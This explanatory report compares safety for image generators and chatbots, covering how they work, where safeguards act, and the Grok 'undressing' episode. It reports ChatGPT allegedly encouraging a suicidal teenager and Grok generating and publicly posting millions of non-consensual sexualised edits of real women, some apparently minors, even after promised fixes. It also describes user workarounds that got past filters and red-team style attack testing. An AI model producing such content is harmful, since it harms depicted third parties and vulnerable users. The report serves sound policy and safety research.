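# Image-Model Safety and Language-Model Safety: Who Is Harmed and Which Safeguards Transfer

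## How image and text generators work and where safeguards act

An image generator turns a written description, an existing picture or both into a new picture. A language model produces text and powers chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers apply safeguards to both kinds of system. These are measures that prevent or reduce harm, from choosing training data to removing a picture after someone has posted it. Whether the two pose one safety problem or two depends largely on whom they harm and how many safeguards work for both.

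Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in southern California, began using ChatGPT regularly for homework help in September 2024. Over the following months he confided in it, and in March he wrote that it was his only friend. PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny* quotes part of the reply from court records: "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." He died by suicide seven months after he began using ChatGPT regularly. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the chatbot had become his "suicide coach". OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied responsibility, saying that he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use, which forbid using it for suicide or self-harm.

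*Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises a class action suit against xAI by a South Carolina woman identified as Jane Doe. She says she posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on the social media platform X on January 2, 2026. The next day she found that Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, had turned it into a picture of her in a revealing bikini and posted it publicly. According to the suit, the picture stayed up for three days, more than a hundred people viewed it, and no label marked it as AI-generated.

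The user is the person who gives a model its instructions. Raine was a user, and the harm his parents allege was to him. In Doe's case, the user was whoever asked Grok to alter the photograph, but the harm fell on Doe. She was a third party, meaning anyone affected by an output they did not request. More specifically, she was the person depicted, meaning a real, identifiable person whose likeness appears in a generated image. Any viewers who mistook the image for a real photograph were also third parties. Doe feared that viewers would make this mistake and think she had taken the picture herself.

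Both text and image generators can contribute to harming either the user or someone else. A user can publish a chatbot's lies about a neighbour, and OpenAI's policies for its image tools cover pictures that promote self-harm, where the likely victim is the person who asked for them.

### Generating text

A chatbot's reply comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the language model takes in all the text so far, including the user's messages, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability sits on "Paris". After "My brother is", it spreads over thousands of possible continuations. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply w₁, w₂, … wₙ to a prompt p is therefore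 a product:

P(w₁ | p) × P(w₂ | p, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | p, w₁, … wₙ₋₁)

Engineers call this method autoregressive because each output becomes part of the next input. The probabilities come from the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program shows the model real text with the continuation hidden and adjusts the weights slightly each time so that the actual next token gets a higher probability.

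A language model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text. In refusal training, developers can train the model further on examples in which a polite "no" follows a harmful request, until a refusal becomes the likely continuation. This needs no outside program. Because the model's output depends on earlier text, the messages in a long conversation also affect its later replies. By the hundredth message, a distressed user may have written much of the text the model responds to.

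### Generating a picture from noise

In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) trace today's image generators back to generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The pictures could be strikingly realistic, but the networks were unstable to train and hard to control. Diffusion models replaced them and became the basis of systems such as OpenAI's DALL·E and the openly published Stable Diffusion.

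A diffusion model learns by repairing damage. Its developers take a picture with a caption and mix in random noise, like the static on an untuned television. In simplified form the mixture is

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

where a runs from 1 (the untouched picture) down to nearly 0 (almost pure static). The model receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and has to estimate the noise. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between that estimate and the noise that the developers really added. After very many such exercises the model can take static away at any level, and the caption tells it what ought to be underneath.

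To generate a picture, the model starts from random noise alone. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes the three components Stable Diffusion uses. A text encoder turns the prompt, say "a red bicycle against a brick wall", into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Several systems use CLIP for this, a network that learned to match pictures with captions and so gives the words "red bicycle" similar numbers to photographs of red bicycles. A denoising network then removes some of the noise at each of a few dozen steps, guided by the encoded prompt. The rough layout appears first, and details such as the spokes and mortar come later. To save computation, the denoising network works on a compressed version of the picture. An autoencoder compresses pictures during training and expands the finished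 result into pixels. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the compressed version of a 512-by-512 picture has 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 colour values in the full picture.

Creţu and colleagues write image generation as x = M(p, z), where a model M takes a prompt p and starting noise z and returns an image x. The same prompt gives a different image with each new draw of noise, so nobody can know exactly what the model will produce from reading the prompt. M also returns an image for any prompt. A plain diffusion model produces no text, so it cannot decline a harmful request in a sentence, as a language model can.

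### Unified models and uploaded photographs

In March 2025 OpenAI moved image generation into the model that also writes ChatGPT's text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), part of the model's safety documentation, contrasts the older DALL·E, a diffusion model, with the new generator, an autoregressive model embedded in ChatGPT. Systems that take in and produce both text and images are called unified models.

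*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for systems that generate both text and images, sorts these systems into three designs. Autoregressive models treat a picture as a sequence of tokens and predict them in order, much as they predict words. Diffusion models refine text and image tokens together, in any order, over repeated passes. Hybrids write text token by token and make pictures by diffusion. Outsiders cannot always tell which design a commercial product uses. The newsletter Interconnects reported a best guess that GPT-4o drafts a picture patch by patch and a diffusion model then finishes it, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

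In all three designs, the model can use what it has learned about language when it generates an image. Leng and colleagues argue that unified models can therefore produce a faithful picture from an abstract or incomplete prompt. Unified models also accept a wider range of inputs. Lee and colleagues test image editing, which takes a picture and an instruction; composition, which merges two pictures; and multi-turn editing, in which each new instruction applies to the previous result. They wrote their test requests so that each part looks harmless alone but the combination is harmful.

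Image editing makes it easier to target people who are not famous. A model that works from text alone can draw a recognisable individual only if its training connected a name with a face, which in practice means people who appear in many captioned photographs, such as politicians and film stars. Jane Doe's real name would most likely have produced a generic woman. A user could personalise the model by training it further on a few pictures of one person, but that took some effort. With editing, the user supplies the face by uploading a photograph. A diffusion model can start from a partly noised copy of the photograph instead of pure static, or use the photograph as guidance alongside the encoded prompt. A unified model converts the photograph into numbers that it processes together with the instruction. Either way, the person need not have appeared in the model's training data, and the user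 needs only one picture, perhaps copied from a social media page.

OpenAI put image-to-image transformation first in its 2025 list of new risks and warned that, without controls, the tool could alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them. The capability has since improved. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) promises that subjects from reference photos will look more recognisable across new settings and styles. With the next version, released in November, users can save a reference image of a person and reuse it in later conversations without uploading it again, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). A likeness that stays recognisable after editing is useful to families and advertisers, but also to people making non-consensual intimate images, which are sexual or nude pictures of a real person made or shared without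 that person's consent.

### Where a safeguard can act

Suppose a user uploads a stranger's photograph to an image service and asks for a version without clothes. Decisions at six points determine whether a finished picture reaches an audience, and the earliest are made long before the request.

Developers can first apply safeguards when they choose the pictures and texts a model learns from. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filters that reduce personal information in the training data and classifiers, programs that sort material into categories, that help keep out explicit content. Creţu and colleagues observe that most filtering of image collections removes things like tiny pictures or ones with uselessly short captions, and that filtering by content is less common. LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned images, is a prominent example of filtering by content.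 Its makers searched it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), sexual imagery of anyone under 18, by comparing files with digital fingerprints of known material and by matching keywords. In the case of the uploaded photograph, a data filter can limit what the model learns about nudity, but it cannot remove the stranger's face, which was never in the training data.

Training turns data into weights, which a developer can still alter afterward. Fine-tuning is further training on a small dataset to change what a model can or will do. A developer might fine-tune a model to weaken a concept or to decline certain requests, and someone else might fine-tune it to undo those changes. Who can fine-tune a model depends on access to its weights. A company that keeps them closed runs the model on its own servers and lets users send requests and receive outputs, although some companies also sell fine-tuning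 as a service. Open weights are weights that a developer has published for anyone to download, run and alter. Anyone who downloads the weights of a diffusion model can also choose the starting noise.

The next safeguard is refusal, which happens when a request arrives. In a service like ChatGPT, the language model reads the request first and can decline to call the image generator. A plain diffusion model has no such stage unless someone puts a language model in front of it.

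A request filter is a separate program that inspects the input and can block it. For a chatbot, the input may be a long conversation in which no single message stands out. For an image editor, it includes the photograph, which the filter has to check together with the instruction, because an instruction that is innocent for a picture of a shop mannequin can be abusive for a picture of a classmate. An output filter inspects the result. An image service can hold a picture until it is complete and check the whole of it before the user sees anything. Chatbots usually display text as they write it, so an output filter has to judge unfinished replies or withdraw words that the user has already read. A service may combine these checks, as OpenAI does by checking words, uploads and finished pictures. A block by a filter and a refusal by the model can look alike from the outside, so Lee and colleagues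 count system-level and model-level refusals separately.

Distribution is the last point where safeguards can act, and it is often beyond the developer's control. OpenAI marks its pictures with a signed record of origin in C2PA, an industry-standard format, and with SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Platforms can label a picture, limit its spread or take it down. In Doe's case, one chatbot both made the picture and posted it, and she alleges that X refused to remove it when she complained. Raine's conversation with ChatGPT was private, so any effect the words had did not depend on publication, and there was no comparable safeguard at this stage.

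Publishing a model's weights changes who controls the points where safeguards act. The developer has already acted on the data and the weights, and the effects of any refusal training are contained in the weights. Filters are separate software, so a person running a private copy can leave them out.

### Attack success rate and the volume of use

Researchers usually test safeguards by sending a system requests for harmful content. The attack success rate is the share of those requests that produce it, so 120 harmful outputs from 1,000 requests is a rate of 12%. A lower rate is safer. Lee and colleagues use three AI models to judge which outputs count as harmful, then average the models' yes-or-no verdicts and their severity ratings from 0 to 3.

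A low rate can mislead. A model that misunderstands a request and draws something harmless lowers the rate without being any safer by design. Lee and colleagues try to reduce this confusion with another score, based on the model's own evaluation of its output. A system that refused every request would also score zero, so OpenAI's 2025 addendum reports a safety measure alongside a measure of how often the system wrongly refuses acceptable requests.

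A user can also get a harmful picture by retrying, since each press of the button draws new noise and makes a new attempt. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Creţu and colleagues use this calculation to define how hard a model is to misuse. If r is 5%, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one harmful picture.

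On September 8, 2026, OpenAI said its image tools were producing more than 3 billion pictures a week, counting both ChatGPT and the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. By early November the company's figure was 4 billion, which also included its coding tool Codex; Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reported the same figure. These totals exclude pictures made with other companies' models and with open models that people run on their own machines. If one picture in every 100,000 were harmful, 3 billion pictures a week would include 30,000 harmful ones. The true share is unknown, and attack success rates cannot be used to estimate it. OpenAI notes that the prompts in its own tests are written to provoke violations and do not show how often such requests occur in ordinary use.

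## Three views on whether image safety is a separate problem

A company that wanted to prevent both the harm Jane Doe describes and the harm Adam Raine's parents allege could build separate safeguards for images and text, or one set for both. It could also put most of its effort outside the model, into the product and the platforms where outputs end up. Researchers, campaigners and company staff have argued for each approach, mostly without responding to one another. The grouping into three views below is this report's own, and several of these writers would accept parts of more than one.

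The separate-problem view is that image models need their own safeguards because they harm different people, by different means, than language models do. The shared-problem view is that text and image safety are one problem and the same methods work for both. The use-and-setting view is that harm depends more on who uses a model, where and for what than on whether it produces text or images.

### The separate-problem view

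The argument starts with who is present in the conversation. When a chatbot's user is in distress, the reply can point to a helpline, and the user can close the window. A woman whose photograph a stranger uploads does not know about the request, and nobody asks her permission. She will not see the model's reply, so safeguards that work by treating the user better do not protect her.

The next premise is that the harm does not depend on fooling anyone. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguish harm to viewers, whom a fake deceives, from harm to the subject, whose likeness someone uses without consent. A picture can do either, both or neither. A fake video of a politician may mislead voters and also damage the politician. A nude that everybody knows is fake misleads nobody but still violates the dignity of the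 woman it depicts. Whether a picture is real is therefore a poor guide to whether it is harmful. A leaked private photograph is real but harmful because its subject did not consent to its release, while a nude self-portrait that an artist makes with AI is fake but harmless because the artist consented.

If that is right, much of the existing work on fake images addresses the wrong problem. Detectors, provenance records and watermarks help viewers tell that a picture is synthetic, but forums that trade in fake nudes often label them as fake already. Qiwei and colleagues think authenticity tools could make things worse. A platform might leave an abusive picture up because its maker had labelled it as AI-generated. A detector that certifies a leaked photograph as genuine would take away the victim's chance to deny it.

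Child-safety organisations reach a similar conclusion for partly different reasons. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) states that "there is nothing fake about the harm it causes", and that using a child's image or identity directly victimises that child. UNICEF also objects to sexual images in which nobody can identify a real child, arguing that they normalise exploitation, feed demand and make it harder for police to find children who need help. This objection would apply even if a model had invented the child entirely, because it does not depend on the consent of a person depicted.

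UNICEF asks companies to prevent such material from circulating, not just to remove it afterwards. Timing matters because a picture is complete as soon as the model returns it, and anyone who has it can copy it. By contrast, a conversation that harms its user may run for months, giving the company many chances to notice and step in.

The last premise, which Qiwei and colleagues point out, is that filtering sexual content or erasing a concept from a model works only if the person running the model cooperates. Many of the people and sites that produce fake nudes run open models and don't want to cooperate. The paper therefore calls for defences that don't depend on them. One is to alter a photograph invisibly before posting it, so that editing models fail on it. Another is to restrict access to research tools that can copy a face from a few pictures. The measure of success would be whether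 the person pictured is still recognisable in the output. The paper bases its description of the attacker on computer-security research on abusive partners, where the attacker knows the victim.

Critics reply that such defences break easily. Compressing the file or updating the model can defeat the protection in an altered photograph, and nobody can protect every picture on the internet. Qiwei and colleagues concede that no defence will be perfect, and say the aim is to make abuse harder. Teenagers and former partners account for much of the abuse, and most of them lack the skill to get round even a weak defence.

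Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, apply the same reasoning to companies. They conclude from the spread of open video models that developers who release capable models without lasting safeguards foreseeably contribute to abuse, and that sites hosting abusive versions amplify it. They reject the argument that one company's precautions are pointless once another has released an unsafe model, drawing a comparison with online piracy. One study they cite found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, although determined users could still find the copies. The comparison works well for casual abusers but less well for the individual victim, because one determined person is enough to make the picture.

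None of these authors compares images with text. Qiwei and colleagues contrast intimate images with the deceptive fakes that detection researchers study, and they want AI safety researchers to take the problem into their own field, which is nearly the opposite of treating it separately. Raza (2026) makes a related complaint in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, arguing that researchers prepared for fakes of public figures, while the dominant harms turned out to be intimate images made by peers, scam calls that use cloned voices and need no images, and fraud that works by emotional manipulation.

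The difference between fake nudes and fake news shows that image safety differs from text safety only if text seldom wrongs an absent person in the way a fake nude does. But a chatbot can write a sexual story about a named classmate who is absent from the conversation. Defenders of the separate-problem view can answer that a picture of her body does far more damage than a paragraph about it. That seems plausible, but it makes the difference one of degree, and how large it is is an empirical question.

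### The shared-problem view

The text encoder in an image generator is often a language model. Qwen-Image, an openly published generator, uses Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts pictures, and Z-Image-Turbo uses the language model Qwen3. If the encoder already represents "a bloodied corpse on a pavement" as violent, that information is available whether the user wants a story or a picture. The overlap is larger in a unified model, so on this view it would be wasteful to train the model about violence separately for text and images.

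Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, extend the idea to models that share no parts. A language model represents a prompt as a set of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Earlier researchers found that harmful and harmless prompts tend to differ along consistent directions in this space, and that shifting the model's internal numbers along such a direction changes its behaviour. Others found similar directions in image and video generators. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, sufficiently capable models converge on similar internal representations of high-level concepts, even when their designs and training data differ. Poppi and colleagues reasoned that, if all of this holds, the direction from "harmful" to "safe" in a language model could be translated into an image generator's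 coordinates and used there. They tried this and report fewer unsafe pictures from every generator they tested.

They call this a modular view of safety, in which a developer learns a safety direction once and reuses it. Developers would not have to collect harmful examples again for each new image model, and a small company could use a safeguard it could not afford to develop. But if text and image systems depend on the same internal signal, a trick that hides a harmful request from one may also hide it from the other.

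Poppi and colleagues define the direction by comparing pairs of prompts that describe nearly the same scene but differ in something a picture would show, such as a man lying still on a city pavement and a bloodied corpse lying there. No such pair exists for consent, because a nude of a woman who agreed to it and a nude of the same woman who did not could be identical. A transferred direction might lead a model to avoid nudity or gore, but it could not distinguish nudes made with consent from those made without it, and the researchers do not claim that it could.

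Industry practice also supports this view, since some large companies already reuse text safeguards for pictures. OpenAI uses a language model for the first check on requests to ChatGPT Images 2.5, and a single monitoring model for later checks on text, uploads and finished pictures. For biological risks, it applies the same account-level enforcement as for its text models, including human review and suspensions.

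It also reused its tests of dangerous knowledge on the image model. Testers asked the model to draw a picture containing its written working and final answer to a question about biology or hacking, then graded the answer by the same criteria they apply to a language model. This test makes sense only because modern image models can write legibly inside a picture, so a picture can convey dangerous instructions just as well as text can.

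The same documentation also offers some support for treating image safety as a separate problem. OpenAI describes these protections as image-specific. It adapted its biological-risk policy for images, and it checks uploaded photographs and the accompanying instructions together for malicious edits. It also lists more convincing deepfakes as a new risk of greater realism, a problem with no close match in text. OpenAI has found that many of the same safety systems can serve both text and images, but it doesn't make the stronger, harder-to-defend claim that text and image safety are one problem.

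### The use-and-setting view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that both camps look for safety in the wrong place. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) begins with phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a malicious link. The email itself may be ordinary, mentioning a deadline and asking the reader to see the linked page. The danger is in the page, which the criminal never shows to the model, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too.

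Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in disinformation. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading frame afterwards. In general, a person who intends harm controls what information the model receives, and will leave out whatever would reveal the purpose. Without that information, a model will help some malicious users and refuse many legitimate ones. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong where the harm would happen, such as spam scanners and lists of dangerous sites for phishing. They also favour reviewing an account's history, since hundreds of requests reveal more about a user than any single request.

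The essay allows exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. That material is wrong whatever anyone does with it, so models should refuse to produce it. The essay at first listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception too. The authors withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person pictured consented, and they now treat such images as an excellent example of their rule. They still think it reasonable for a developer to refuse all nudes, because the world loses much less from that than from a ban on emails.

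Some simple arithmetic shows how these two positions fit together. Suppose that a fraction p of the requests for some type of content are abusive, that each abusive request a system grants does harm H, and that each legitimate request it refuses costs L. If the system cannot tell the requests apart, refusing all of them does less damage than granting all of them when

p × H > (1 − p) × L

If one in a thousand requests for an email is a phishing attempt, refusing such requests is justified only if the harm from each phishing attempt is more than 999 times the loss from refusing an honest request. If half of the requests to undress a photograph are abusive, the harm need only exceed the loss. These figures are invented, but they show why a model that cannot tell whether the person pictured consented might still be right to refuse. The argument about missing information is not enough to decide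 where to put a safeguard. That also depends on the share of requests that are abusive (p), the harm each one does (H) and the loss from refusing an honest one (L), which differ greatly between emails and nude images.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues support the premise about consent, although they want more from developers than Narayanan and Kapoor do. They acknowledge that a model needs identical or very similar abilities to make consensual sexual content and abusive content, so restricting one also restricts the other to some extent. Narayanan and Kapoor concede a point to those who think images are special, because they judge that open models add substantially to the risk of non-consensual intimate images but little to the existing risk of automated searches for software flaws.

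A related argument shaped policy at OpenAI. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang (2025), who then led the company's model behaviour team, explained the rules for the image generator launched in ChatGPT that March. She described a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm. She argued, partly from humility, that employees of an AI company should not decide what people may create and cannot foresee most of the good uses. The losses from refusals also go unnoticed, she argued, because the jokes, lessons and designs they prevent are never made.

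The model used to refuse requests to make a person in a picture look heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that being heavy or Asian was offensive. The company stopped treating such edits as offensive in themselves. It also allowed hate symbols such as swastikas in educational or cultural settings, while working on better ways to recognise harmful uses. It kept stronger restrictions on anything involving people under 18.

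OpenAI chose an opt-out for public figures. It created a list that anyone its models could depict might join, instead of deciding who was important enough to protect. This respects the wishes of politicians who object to being depicted and leaves satirists free to depict those who don't. But it also assumes that anyone who hasn't opted out has agreed. Qiwei and colleagues consider it a harm to use someone's likeness in a way she has not agreed to, so on their view a person would have to opt in first. The opt-out suits people who know that strangers are likely to depict them, which Doe had no particular reason to expect.

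Jang does not fully fit the use-and-setting view. She thought images called for extra care because they are visceral and cross language barriers, and she said "more precise technical levers" made looser rules possible. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any lever inside a model can be precise enough when the relevant facts are outside it. They and Jang agree mainly that a model should not refuse a whole subject just because some people will abuse it.

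### The free-expression case

Free-speech advocates object to broad refusals on both principled and practical grounds. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, argue that a generator should be less restrictive than a social media platform because it shows content to the person who asked for it, whereas a platform puts content in front of people who did not. On this reasoning, the stricter controls belong at the point of distribution, and a company needs a solid public-interest reason to refuse a request outright, such as preventing child sexual abuse material. In other cases it could add context or opposing facts. They also warn that refusals can drive users to services that specialise in hateful material.

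They tested chatbots with 140 prompts on controversial subjects, and the chatbots refused 40% of them. Every chatbot refused to write a post opposing transgender women's participation in women's sports, while most agreed to write one supporting it. The test covered only text, and the reasoning fits text better than images. An offensive essay that only the requester reads affects mainly the requester, but a requested nude of a colleague uses her likeness even if the file never leaves the computer. Whether that wrongs her before anyone else sees it is a moral question that measurement can't settle. And when one chatbot both makes and posts the picture, as in Doe's case, a platform has no opportunity to intervene between generation and distribution.

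*Did Grok break the law?*, by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a US free-speech organisation, focuses on government. It argues that existing law already reaches many people who use AI to create or share illegal images. FIRE fears that new rules written in anger would also restrict lawful expression, since the US Constitution generally protects nudity and sexual content involving adults. Its preferred path is for xAI to tighten its own product in response to public pressure and the threat of lawsuits. The two organisations disagree about company refusals. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt think that a few dominant companies can restrict speech significantly, while FIRE regards their design choices as far less dangerous than state control.

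### The factual questions

Part of the dispute is about values, but much of it turns on things that researchers can measure.

The separate-problem view depends on images mainly harming people other than the user, and text mainly harming users. If chatbots often harm outsiders too, then harm to outsiders is a feature of certain abuses, not of image models as such. The distinction between the two kinds of output has also started to become less clear. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies images that are dangerous because of what they enable, such as a diagram of a hazardous procedure or a forged record. One of its examples is a cheerful cartoon poster that gives unsafe advice about medicines. The poster puts whoever follows the advice at risk, much as a bad answer from a chatbot would.

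One test of the shared-problem view is whether a model that refuses to describe something in text also refuses to draw it. The view predicts only a small difference in refusal rates, especially in unified models. A large difference would mean that understanding a request and declining to draw it are more separate inside the model than the view assumes. The same test applies to filters and to changes in the training data, and the results may differ between them.

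Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest where abusive and innocent requests look alike. But a system might recognize an instruction to undress the person in an uploaded photograph as abusive from the request alone, without knowing whether that person consented. If filters can stop most such edits while blocking few legitimate ones, safeguards close to the model can achieve more than the comparison with email suggests.

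Qiwei and colleagues expect that when users control the model, safeguards that depend on the operator will fail. This would make image safety a separate problem only if text safeguards still worked under user control, or if private copies of image models did more damage than private copies of language models.

The value of imperfect barriers is also uncertain. Kamachee and colleagues expect them to reduce total abuse because many abusers are young and unskilled. But if those people move to another free website, a careful company protects its own service while protecting few of the people whose photographs its users might have uploaded.

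## Who is harmed by generated images

Grok, xAI's chatbot, provides the most detailed evidence on whether image models mainly harm people who never used them. For several weeks, it posted altered photographs on X in reply to almost anyone who asked, so outsiders could count them.

### The Grok episode

xAI added the feature in stages. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of a privacy investigation, gives the dates. From March 2025 people could ask the @Grok account for new pictures, and about a month later they could ask it to edit existing ones. In July xAI introduced a model called Grok Imagine, which kept faces more recognisable. On December 23 and 24 an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures across X, including other users' pictures. The button led to Grok's own website,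 where results stayed private unless the user shared them. The @Grok account, by contrast, posted its answer in the public thread where the request appeared.

*Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* (Gold, 2026) cites researchers at Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, who found that adult-content creators may have started the trend by asking Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves as marketing. Almost immediately, other users made similar requests about women who did not appear to have consented. xAI began investigating on December 28. That day the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls, aged roughly 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing.

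Three days later Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Conger and colleagues found that the women depicted included influencers, musicians and actresses, as well as others who seemed to be ordinary users of X. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, describes Maddie, a 23-year-old student who had posted a photograph of herself with her boyfriend at a bar. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another had it replace the bikini with dental floss.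 She and her friends reported the pictures to X, but she never received a response.

Some users seem to have wanted to humiliate people as much as to sexualize them. One asked Grok to make a costume performer who had survived cancer look bald, as if she were ill. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok added a bikini to an image of the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent killed in Minneapolis on January 7. Grok also accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor.

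On January 8, xAI began letting only paying subscribers request images from @Grok. It told the Canadian commissioner that it also stopped the account that day from answering requests for sexualised pictures of identifiable people. On January 9, Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still made pictures for people who did not pay. On January 14, X announced that no one, including subscribers, could use the Grok account to edit real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) also quotes a measure that blocks users from generating such pictures on X in places where they are illegal.

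xAI says it also extended its first block to the app and website on January 14. It later barred non-paying users from the app's main image tab, limited what they could make in the chat tab, and improved its checks for requests to remove clothing and for pictures of minors.

About a week after the announcement, Conger and colleagues wrote that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but had produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that the app and website still made sexual content in private, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's account. Grok also removed a Verge reporter's clothes from photographs he uploaded of himself, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

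Nine Reuters reporters sent Grok controlled requests, and Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in one round and 29 of 43 in the next, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images* adds that some of the requests stated that the person had not consented. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model cannot know whether someone consented does not explain the failures on those requests, because the requests included that information.

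By April there was much less of this material in public view. NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* describes a review of a month of posts on X that found dozens of sexualised pictures and videos of real people, none of them naked and none apparently a minor. Users had changed their methods. Some uploaded a woman's photograph with a drawing of a stick figure with its legs apart and asked Grok to match the pose. Others asked it to swap the clothes of women in two photographs. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that in June WIRED found explicit, photorealistic pictures of celebrities among the public creations on Grok Imagine. xAI took down the links WIRED had found.

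X Corp. told the Canadian commissioner that its changes had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", but the commissioner could not tell what total had halved. In June he found that neither company had shown that its safeguards worked. Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* reports that when Virginia and Oregon sued in November, X replied that it would keep adjusting its protections as abusers changed tactics.

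Independent evidence suggests that the early restrictions reduced public abuse. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit that investigates algorithms, found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 Grok images from late December. By January 13 and 14, the share in AI Forensics' sample was close to 10%, according to the Canadian findings. These later images came after the paywall and the first block but barely after X's announcement. Some of the drop may also be due to the craze fading.

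### What the estimates counted

Most news coverage relied on a few estimates of the volume. The earliest widely quoted estimate came from Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher who analysed the @Grok account's posts over 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The other top five websites for such material averaged 79 new images an hour over the same day.

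Conger and colleagues took their total of 4.4 million from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether a picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all the posts sexualised women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online hate, classed 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 Grok images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the group then applied that proportion to an estimated total of 4.6 million images to reach its estimate of 3 million.

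| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of more than 20,000 images |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, January 5 to 6 | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
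| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 3 million of 4.6 million |

The estimates look fairly close when converted to hourly rates. The Times figure is about 8,300 sexualised images of women an hour, the CCDH figure is about 11,400 of anyone, and Oh's is 6,700. The estimates of Grok's total output differ more. Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. If that share applies to the day she studied, the account was posting about 7,900 images an hour in total, while the Times total averages more than 20,000. Oh's day may have been quieter than most, or she may have captured only part of the output.

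Sampling error explains little of the difference. The CCDH's 65% comes from a sample of 20,000 images, so its margin of error is less than one percentage point. Sampling error matters more for the estimate for children, because the group found only 101 sexualised images of them. Scaling up from those images gives the group's published estimate of about 23,000, but sampling error alone means the number could be roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Judging age by eye or by software adds an error that nobody has measured.

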